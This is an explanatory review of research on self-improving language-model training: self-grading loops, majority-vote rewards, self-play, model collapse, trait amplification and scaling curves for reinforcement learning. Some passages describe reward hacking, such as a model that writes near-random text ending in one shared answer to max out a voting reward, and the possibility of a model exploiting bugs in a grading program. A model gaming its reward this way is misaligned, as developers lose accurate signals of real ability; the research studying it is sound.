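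In ImProver 2, two of the three measures improved more in the second round than in the first, but gains then shrank and turned negative. Ahuja and colleagues adjusted the training settings between rounds, which may account for some of this pattern. They think the model first learned the most common and useful ways of rewriting proofs, leaving later rounds with narrower and noisier examples. The model also attempted riskier changes. When it tried to remove named theorems, it produced valid proofs for 75 percent of problems before training, 46 percent after two rounds and 37 percent after three.

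### Rise and collapse

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied a faster version of the loop. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, and rewarded them based on whether their code passed its tests. If failing answers earn zero reward, they don't affect a basic REINFORCE update, so each step is a small round of finetuning on correct answers. Costello and colleagues also point out this connection.

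In a single 200-step run, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end. Lin saw the same rise and fall after chaining ten runs of 20 steps, each continuing from the last. The average final pass rate over five random seeds was 11.8 percent for the 7B model and 4.9 percent for the 3B model. A pilot run with Google's Gemma 3 4B peaked at 32.8 percent and ended at zero.

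The reward came from running the code, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the collapse. Lin thinks training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows its answers around brittle patterns. A KL penalty didn't help. In each of three successive 50-step runs, the pass rate reached at least 94 percent, but it ended at 6, 75 and 22 percent without the penalty, and at 7, 10 and 8 percent with it. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to the degraded state left by the previous run.

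Choosing when to stop training worked better. Another 20 steps of training led to a pass rate of 81 percent when they started from the model saved at step 50 of the long run, but zero when they started from the one saved at step 150. A rule that carried the best version of each run into the next, and shortened the next run accordingly, raised the 7B model's final average from 11.8 to 22.2 percent, though with only three seeds. GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, reached 20.7 percent without such a rule.

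With both algorithms, the final pass rate in each short run was about 17 points below its peak. Noise may explain some of that gap, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even without a real decline. The falls to near zero are too large for noise to explain. Such falls also aren't inevitable with a reliable check, since scores in ByteDance's runs with program-checked rewards improved throughout training. Single long runs of this kind have their own scaling curves.

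Damage can also go unnoticed if the developer tests only the task used for training. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on GSM8K with IRPO, a method that learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Over three rounds, its GSM8K score stayed between 91 and 92 percent, while its accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.6 to 48.4 to 41.3 percent. When they used HSIR's data with the same kind of training, medical accuracy stayed near 53.5 percent.

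### Gains that accelerate

The strongest evidence against diminishing returns comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They made the problems slightly longer in each round instead of reusing the same ones. Their main model had only 14 million parameters and learned only one task at a time.

In one experiment, a model learned from 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, trained on its own answers, moved on to 18 digits, and so on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it was never given correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. A model that began by copying strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of over 120.

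The loop works because a model that has mastered problems of one length can usually solve slightly longer ones. Lee and colleagues added one digit per round and found that the number of further lengths on which the model was over 99 percent accurate grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They then trained the model on all of these lengths at once, so each round added more digits.

Suppose the model can always handle problems 10 percent longer than those it has trained on. Starting from 16 digits, it would reach 100 digits in 20 rounds, compared with 84 rounds at one digit per round. Each gain is 1.1 times the last, so k is 1.1 and length grows exponentially. In multiplication, going from 5-digit to 10-digit numbers took 19 rounds with larger steps, down from 41.

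Growth is less dramatic per unit of compute because longer problems take more text. If every round has the same number of problems, the amount of text and the gain both grow in proportion to problem length. Each extra digit therefore takes about the same amount of text, so returns are linear in text. They are somewhat below linear in compute, since a transformer does more work per token as its input gets longer, but they are still far better than the logarithmic returns from adding human comparisons.

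### What the acceleration needs

If the model trains on too many of its own mistakes, it makes more of them on problems of the next length, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". When they trained a model to add numbers written in the normal order, training failed within a few rounds. After they removed suspiciously short answers, accuracy stayed above 98 percent up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed stricter filtering. The team trained five copies of the model and kept an answer only when at least four agreed. At one stage, the copies averaged 31 percent accuracy on 5-by-6-digit problems, but 93 percent of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Voting and the length filter together brought the models to near-perfect accuracy on 9-by-9-digit problems by round 31. Without filtering, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was only 13.7 percent after seven rounds.

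Neither filter uses an outside check. Lee and colleagues tested one only on mazes, where a program confirmed that each move was legal and that the path ended in the right place. This check worked about as well as voting. In the accelerated runs, however, they used accuracy on test problems with known answers to decide how far to extend each round. This brought in outside information where a mistake would do the most damage, and they note that a practical system would need a substitute for that information.

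When the team deliberately added wrong answers to the training data, the model tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five. It still repeated the specific mistakes it had trained on, but it could learn the next length if correct answers sufficiently outnumbered wrong ones.

There is little evidence from larger models. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with pretrained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only on addition with the last digit first. Both extended their range faster than the 14-million-parameter model, and the 3B model did best. This is encouraging for scale, but models can improve at this task just by applying one simple procedure more reliably. A model that already knows how to add can get 99 percent of 100-digit sums completely right by reducing its error rate to about one digit in 10,000.

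The GSM8K and MedQA experiments reused a fixed set of problems, so their shrinking gains don't show that larger models can't accelerate in the same way. A fair test would give the model new problems just beyond its current ability in every round. For addition, a program can generate these by making the numbers one digit longer, but Lee and colleagues say that how to define difficulty is still an open question in mathematics more broadly and in ordinary language. Their models also wrote only the answers, not the problems.

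## Repeated finetuning when the model judges itself

Most questions have no answer key, test suite or proof checker. To train on them without collecting human labels, a developer can have the model grade its own answers, finetune it on the ones it rates highly, and repeat. The model can also write the questions. This loop needs only compute and could in principle run on any subject. In most published experiments, though, nearly all the gains come within a few rounds, and further training often undoes them.

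### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own grades only if its better answers tend to get higher grades. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, for example the percentage that are correct. A model g grades the answers, and the developer discards those with low grades. The gap is the resulting improvement in average quality:

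gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Finetuning trains the model to write answers like the ones that passed. If the finetuned model matches their average quality to within ε, the gain from the round is within ε of the gap.

Suppose a model gets a question right 40 percent of the time and, when grading its own answers, passes 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 correct and 24 wrong ones pass, so 57 percent of the passing answers are correct, a gap of 17 points over the original 40 percent. A model that imitated the passing answers perfectly would gain 17 points, however many answers the developer sampled. If the grader passed 60 percent of both correct and wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

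The gain from a second round depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes. If they are random, a wrong answer that passed once may fail the next time, so each round doubles the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy climbs from 57 to 73 to 84 percent. But if the model always approves the same wrong answers, every answer it writes after the first round will pass. Filtering then removes nothing, and the gap is zero.

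### Larger models judge themselves better

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every test question in GSM8K and in MATH, which has harder problems, and then graded them. The grades came from the probability the model gave to the label "Correct", from a verdict or score it gave after reasoning, or from a knockout tournament between answers.

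For the smallest models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though these models answered some questions correctly. One exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, which had a gap of 3.4 points with a well-chosen cutoff on the label probability, compared with 2.4 points for the 72-billion-parameter version.

A strong model has fewer errors left to remove, and they are harder to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also computed a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room for improvement. In the example above, it is 17 out of a possible 60 points, or 0.29. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a different rate in each model family. The return on compute would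 then be sublinear.

The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model wrote the answers and another graded them, the gap grew with the grader's size and shrank with the writer's size. In a model that does both jobs, these two effects work against each other.

The gap also depends on the task. The 72B Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below one point, as it was for every smaller version. A model that doesn't know a fact can't easily recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72B model solved only 9 percent, but filtering added 17 points. The 7B version had no gap, although checking a sudoku is easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models have seen little sudoku checking in pretraining and can't reason well enough to make up for it.

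### The gap closes within three rounds

Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the 7B model graded by label probability, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Results on MATH were similar. Larger models may therefore gain more per round, but in these tests they did not keep improving for more rounds.

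In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps because they also learned the answer format that the test required. Gemma 2 probably did the same in the runs with checked answers.

As the loop continued, a single answer was more likely to be correct, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many fell as the models' answers became less varied. A likely reason is that a model discards some rare correct answers it fails to recognise, then settles on a wrong answer to those questions. Combining grading methods that make different mistakes can help. For the 72B Qwen-2 model, three methods used separately had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

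Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. These models grade their own responses and train on the results. Song and colleagues note that this work had already found the same early saturation, but had not separated the quality of the grading from other effects of finetuning.

Later studies mostly agree. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) again found a plateau, in small models from the Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 families. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became less accurate at grading as it trained, and after eight passes through the data it was less accurate at grading than at solving. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the largest gains came from a final round with correct labels, and that even a 27-billion-parameter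 Gemma model had trouble checking solutions.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest with formal checkers and weakest when a model relies on its own assessment. People still audited the results of nearly all the systems surveyed.

### Majority votes help, then collapse

A model can also grade itself by comparing its own answers instead of writing verdicts. It answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, sampling 32 answers to each problem.

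On two of the three training sets, the model's accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled, matching ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate for the first 400 to 600 steps, peaked at about 75 percent of what training with known answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier sets.

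After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all the votes agree. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, much as in overoptimisation against a learned reward model, except that here the flawed reward came from the policy's own votes.

Even without this shortcut, voting has a limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a voting reward, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the model's most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it answers correctly 20 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 44 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer,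 accuracy rises to 60 percent and stops. The first group adds 24 points to the average, but the second subtracts 8 because the model can no longer answer those problems correctly.

This calculation treats each problem separately. Learning to solve one problem can change which answer gets the most votes on another, so the limit isn't absolute. But Shafayat and colleagues found little sign that improved votes made further improvement easier. When they took all the votes from the original model and never updated them, training was more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so k, the multiplication factor through better labels, must have been close to zero in that experiment.

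Two other remedies worked. A set of problems with known answers, 1 percent of the training data, was enough to show when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the hard problems delayed the collapse and let the model improve through three passes over the data.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. According to the paper's theory, all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when the answers it is confident in tend to be correct. Training on very small datasets avoided the collapse. Performance also kept improving in preliminary runs where the model explicitly checked its solutions.

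In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting stayed stable under long training only for a maths-specialised model trained on mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under ordinary voting on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Voting accuracy remained stable, however, when the method also used votes on a rephrased version of each question.

### When the model writes the questions

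Voting on a fixed set of problems eventually leaves nothing to disagree about. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore trained two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. If a share p of the Solver's answers to a question agree with its most common answer, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is highest when p is one half, where the Solver is least certain. In each round, the trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The developers keep the questions on which three to seven answers agree, label each with the majority answer, and train the Solver on them for 15 steps.

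The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. In a second experiment, a single model played both roles. Gemini, a much stronger model, judged whether the labels were correct.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels (%) | Score, one model | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
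| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

With two models, the first round accounted for 84 percent of the total gain up to the peak. Some of that gain didn't depend on training the Challenger, since questions from an untrained Challenger also raised the Solver's score, to 45.0.

The questions did get harder. The Solver from the first round got 59 percent of that round's questions right and only 47 percent of the third round's. But the labels got worse, because the rule that selects hard questions also selects those on which a majority vote is least reliable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, reports that labels became more accurate over three rounds. Its model began with some correctly labelled problems and chose further ones from an existing pool.

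Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline in R-Zero. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when only 49 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on data they wrote themselves also makes models less varied and amplifies their biases.

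Larger models kept improving for more rounds in R-Zero, whereas model size did not affect how quickly the gap closed in *Mind the Gap*. The loops differ in several ways, including where the questions come from, and R-Zero compared only models of up to 4 billion parameters in this test. Neither experiment shows how many rounds of improvement a current frontier model could sustain.

Developers have begun to extend self-play to tasks without a single correct answer. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the question writer and the solver. It relies on a preset collection of preference pairs, so its standard for good answers still comes partly from outside the training loop.

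### Does each round add anything to learn?

In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, proposed a way to tell when such a loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure its average loss on the next round's text and subtract its loss on the text it has just learned. They call the difference the "learnable information gain". If the small model fits the old text perfectly, this equals

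KL divergence of the new text from the old + entropy of the new text − entropy of the old text

Entropy measures how varied and unpredictable a body of text is. The gain is positive when a round contains patterns the previous round lacked, and zero when the two rounds are alike.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4B Qwen3 model. The information gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4. The table shows results on 500 MATH problems that the model had not trained on, with eight solutions sampled per problem.

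| Round | Accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Accuracy also rose, levelled off and then fell with five other ways of running the loop. In every case, the information gain dropped below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised the average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, close to what the developers would have got by using the test answers to pick the best round.

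The measure tracks novelty rather than usefulness, so random text, which is hard for the small model to predict, would score highly. The measure can also be zero when the new text differs from the old but is more repetitive, because the fall in entropy cancels the KL divergence. It works as a warning signal in these experiments because the loops tend to run out of novelty before accuracy falls. When Wang and colleagues added outside problems resembling those the model got wrong, the average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points. This supports their view that the loop lacked new material.

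Some loops keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, but in *Dr. Zero* (2026), search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained little or nothing after the second round.

*RemoteZero* (2026), on reasoning about satellite images, suggests that the number of questions matters. Its model stopped improving by the sixth round on a fixed set of questions, but kept improving when the developers doubled the number of questions each round. Even if each doubling brings the same gain, performance grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

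### Training on unfiltered answers

Developers may also train on a model's answers without grading them, sometimes by accident, as AI-written text spreads across the web. If a new model R learns to predict text written by an old model Q, its expected loss is the entropy of Q plus the KL divergence between Q and R. The loss is lowest when R equals Q, so perfect imitation doesn't improve on the old model, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

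A finite training sample leaves out some rare outputs, and the next model may never produce them. Zenil and colleagues calculate how quickly diversity falls for a simple model that copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs. They measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and it shrinks by a fraction 1/N each round, on average. Half the diversity is gone after about 693 rounds with 1,000 samples per round, or about 69 rounds with 100. Researchers call this kind of degradation over successive models "model collapse".

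*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in language models in 2024. It also reports that Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of AI-written data can cause collapse, so that adding more data stops helping. However, Zenil and colleagues point to work in which models degraded when synthetic text replaced the original data, but not when developers added synthetic text to the original data.

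Their calculation shows why a little original data can be enough. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the original data, with weight α, and the previous model. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. With α at 0.1, about a tenth of the error is left after 22 rounds. The error can shrink towards zero even if the weight does too. If the weight is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its starting value.

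Keeping the original data therefore prevents decay in this model, as long as the samples are large enough to keep random errors small. It only brings the model back to the original data, so any further improvement has to come from grading, new data or some other source of selection.

### Traits that persist, fade or grow

Repeated training could also strengthen a model's quirks, such as flattery or hostility to people. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They finetuned a model on a small set of examples to give it a trait, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and continued for several cycles. Another language model scored the strength of the trait out of 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the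 fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

When each cycle restarted from the original model, most traits stayed the same or faded. With documents as training text, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Whether a trait grew could depend on small changes in the data. In chat training, a superstitiously optimistic personality grew stronger when the first model learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when it learned from 26. With more data, traits lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When traits did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and the superstitiously optimistic model ended up writing mostly emojis.

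With preference training, by contrast, traits often grew until they reached an extreme when each cycle continued from the latest model instead of restarting. Roe and colleagues used DPO to train each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Growth is to be expected from this setup, since every comparison favours whatever distinguishes the current model from the original. With restarts, the growth mostly disappeared, and in the one configuration where traits still grew, they stopped growing after the second cycle.

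So a closed loop can amplify a change over many rounds if the training signal keeps pushing in the same direction and each round builds on the last. In this experiment, the signal pushed towards a stronger personality. For ability to grow this way, a model's preferences would have to keep identifying better answers as it improved, and the gap measurements show that models fall short of this.

### Can a closed loop add information?

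The plateau has a theoretical explanation. If a model's writing depends on some fact about the world only through what the model has learned from, then by the data-processing inequality, the writing can't contain more information about that fact than the data does. So a model that trains on its own writing can't learn anything about the world that was missing from its original data, however many rounds it runs.

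The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't show how close a model already is to it. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of n positions, one of which is marked. The full list reveals the marked position, but someone who has checked only b positions has learned, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

For a list of 1,024 positions, the full answer contains 10 bits. Checking a quarter of the list gives 2.8 bits on average, and checking half gives 5.5. More computation makes more of the list's information usable, even though the list never changes. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, but finding them may take enormous effort.

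After finetuning, a model that needed 32 attempts and a vote to find an answer can often give it in one attempt. *SeRL* (2025) describes the benefit of majority-vote rewards this way. Another vote over the same questions then adds little, and further improvement requires harder questions, a longer search or a better way of recognising success.

The theorem therefore limits models seriously on trivia, where a missing fact has to come from outside, but only weakly on mathematics, where the answer follows from the question. Chess programs became stronger by playing against themselves because the rules determined who had won. Zenil and colleagues accept such cases and argue that a training loop needs a standard of success that doesn't just reflect the model's current judgments. A system can meet this requirement while generating all its own training data, as long as something other than the model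 can show that its answers are wrong.

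## More compute for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers who repeatedly finetune a model on its own correct answers soon run short of useful examples. They get longer-lasting gains from one continuous run of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each problem and a program grades them. This leaves no reward model to exploit, although the model can still exploit bugs in the grading program.

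Returns are also much easier to measure than in RLHF. Training directly aims to raise the share of new problems that the policy solves, and a program can measure that share at any point in a run without human graders or a gold model. Such runs can still collapse, as Lin's did, but researchers have learned to keep some stable for thousands of steps. The resulting curves are the most complete available for any stage after pretraining.

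### A curve with a ceiling

The main reference is a study from Meta and several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing. Every 100 steps the policy answered each held-out problem 16 times. The share of correct answers, R, followed this formula after C GPU-hours:

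R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run and comparing its forecast with the second half. In the longest run, the fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the measured curve leveled off near 0.65 by 100,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered its forecast to 0.74.

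In the newsletter article *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert warns against reading too much into the law. He considers these curves much less fundamental than the ones for pretraining loss, because accuracy on held-out problems from the training set has an upper bound and depends on the choice of problems. He thinks the curves mainly help a developer decide which training method is worth a long run. He also finds the problem set rather easy, because 8-billion-parameter models can solve most data of this kind after simple finetuning on examples of reasoning.

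### What raises the ceiling

Some design choices changed the ceiling, A, and others mostly changed how quickly the policy approached it. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645, but the policy needed 11,300 GPU-hours instead of 2,500 to make half its gain. Larger batches had a similar effect. Small batches did better early on but then fell behind, so short runs would have led a developer to choose the worse batch size.

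In the early tests, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these mismatches disturb the updates. Replacing the training objective of DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

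Other choices mainly saved compute. In the basic setup, chips sit idle while the slowest answers finish. Khatri and colleagues instead sent each new version of the policy to the chips generating answers immediately, even mid-answer, and the policy reached its ceiling sooner. They also classed batch averaging, reward scaling and problem order as choices that mainly save compute.

The division is less clear than their summary suggests. In one of their tests, dropping problems that the policy already solved at least 90 percent of the time also raised the ceiling. When they undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling never moved by more than 0.02, about as much as it varied between identical runs. Even the precision fix made little difference there, although it did help a larger model. The early tests had lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some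 of the methods became unstable soon afterwards. A low ceiling in such a short test may therefore reflect unstable training rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

### Where returns are more than proportional

Let s be the share of the possible gain that the policy has already made, so that s runs from 0 to 1. The formula then becomes

s / (1 − s) = (C/C_mid)^B

Taking logarithms gives ln s − ln(1 − s) = B ln C plus a constant. A small change ds alters the left side by ds/s + ds/(1 − s), which equals ds/(s(1 − s)), and it alters the right side by B·dC/C. Multiplying both by 1 − s gives ds/s = B(1 − s)·dC/C, so

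elasticity of the gain = B(1 − s)

With B at 2, the elasticity starts at 2, reaches 1 when the policy has made half its total gain, and then falls towards zero, so returns are superlinear up to the halfway point and sublinear after it. For any B above 1, the change comes at s = 1 − 1/B. If B is 1 or less, returns are never superlinear.

The table applies this to the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The last two columns follow from theirs.

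| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Share of gain when returns turn sublinear | GPU-hours at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 48% | 2,400 |
| 8 answers per problem instead of 16 | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 | 59% | 3,000 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 47% | 10,600 |
| Larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 41% | 8,800 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 39% | 3,300 |
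| Joint run, mathematics | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 51% | 3,000 |
| Joint run, programming | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 8% | 180 |

The fitted curves imply that every run begins with superlinear returns, but the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early training is erratic. For programming, the curve turns sublinear long before the fit begins, and by then the elasticity is already about 0.6. For the standard recipe, the data cover superlinear returns only from 1,500 to 2,400 GPU-hours, a range with about six measurements, over which 62 percent more compute brings 80 percent more gain.

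Khatri and colleagues describe the reward as rising almost linearly before 1,500 GPU-hours. That would put the elasticity near 1, whereas the formula implies nearly 2. So returns in these runs were roughly proportional to compute at first, somewhat better than proportional for a short while, and less than proportional after that. In Lambert's experience, a model often makes about 80 percent of its gain in the first few steps. In that case, a developer would hardly notice a phase of better-than-proportional returns.

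Returns to compute fall steeply later in training. Under the standard recipe, the policy reaches half its total gain after about 2,500 GPU-hours, 90 percent after 8,000 and 99 percent after 28,000. At 16,000 GPU-hours, one percent more compute adds 0.05 percent to the gain.

Late in the run, each doubling of compute cuts the gap between R and its ceiling, A, to about a quarter of its previous size, which is much faster than pretraining reduces its loss. But even at that ceiling, 39 percent of answers are still wrong.

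### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Several developers describe their gains with a simpler, log-linear formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref)

C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. The elasticity of the gain is 1/ln(C/C_ref), so returns are sublinear except at the very start of the line, but the gain has no ceiling. The two formulas predict different gains at higher compute, but they are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis.

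Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Up to step 200, each formula accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in scores on average.

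After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for programming and planning. This was a harder test than that of Khatri and colleagues, who used only problems like those in training. But the forecasts held only for runs up to twice as long, which is little help to a developer planning a run ten times as long.

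The paper also offers a reason why both shapes appear. Suppose a model solves a problem by picking a method and then carrying it out, and picks a suitable method with probability u. In a simplified version with a single training problem, where the model's skill at carrying out methods stays fixed, basic reinforcement learning raises u at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]². Progress is about 640 times slower at u = 0.01 than at u = 0.5, because the model almost never finds a success to learn from. It slows again near u = 1, because there are few failures to contrast with the successes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that both formulas closely approximate this path over a limited range. This explains why both fit, but doesn't establish which one a developer should use to extrapolate beyond the data.

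Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that a commercial model's accuracy on its training problems grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement-learning steps, both for single answers and for pass@16. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. However, the results are plotted against steps, and not all steps use the same amount of compute. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to lengthen its answers again.

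### Dividing a fixed budget

The gain from a compute budget also depends on how the developer allocates it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of answers the policy generates, which is problems per step times answers per problem times steps.

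The best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget, then levelled off. With few answers per problem, the policy improved quickly but plateaued early, while with more it started slowly and kept improving for longer. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, 512 answers per problem gave the best results at the largest budgets, and 2,048 gave no further improvement. On problems that it almost never solved, the best number was smaller, because the policy learns nothing from extra answers to a problem when none of them are correct.

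These numbers are much higher than in RLHF, where Hou and colleagues saw most of the benefit by 4 answers per prompt. Improving on one problem can make the policy worse at another. Without this interference, taking more steps would in theory be better than sampling more answers per problem. At equal compute, runs with more answers per problem left fewer of the training problems unsolved and spread the improvement more evenly.

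On the easier problems, the extra answers mainly made the policy more consistent, so that it more often got all four attempts right, while on the hard ones they mainly helped it find a solution at all. The number of problems per step mattered less. On the easier set, varying it changed the final score by about 2 percent, compared with 9 percent for the number of answers. The team advises choosing the number of answers to suit the budget, using the fewest problems per step that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more steps.

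The policy could benefit from more compute when it had more training problems. With 6,000 problems, results kept improving up to 512 answers per problem. With 500 problems, 256 answers per problem worked best, and 512 led to overfitting. So results from a run with fixed settings and a fixed set of problems level off sooner than the best results a developer could get by adjusting both as the compute budget grows.

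Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, added model size and the compute used for marking to the comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on equal compute budgets, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer answers and training steps. When simple rules decided the reward for the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72 percent of the budget for updating the policy. When a 7-billion-parameter model marked individual reasoning steps, the best share fell to about 45 percent, partly because marking used some of the compute.

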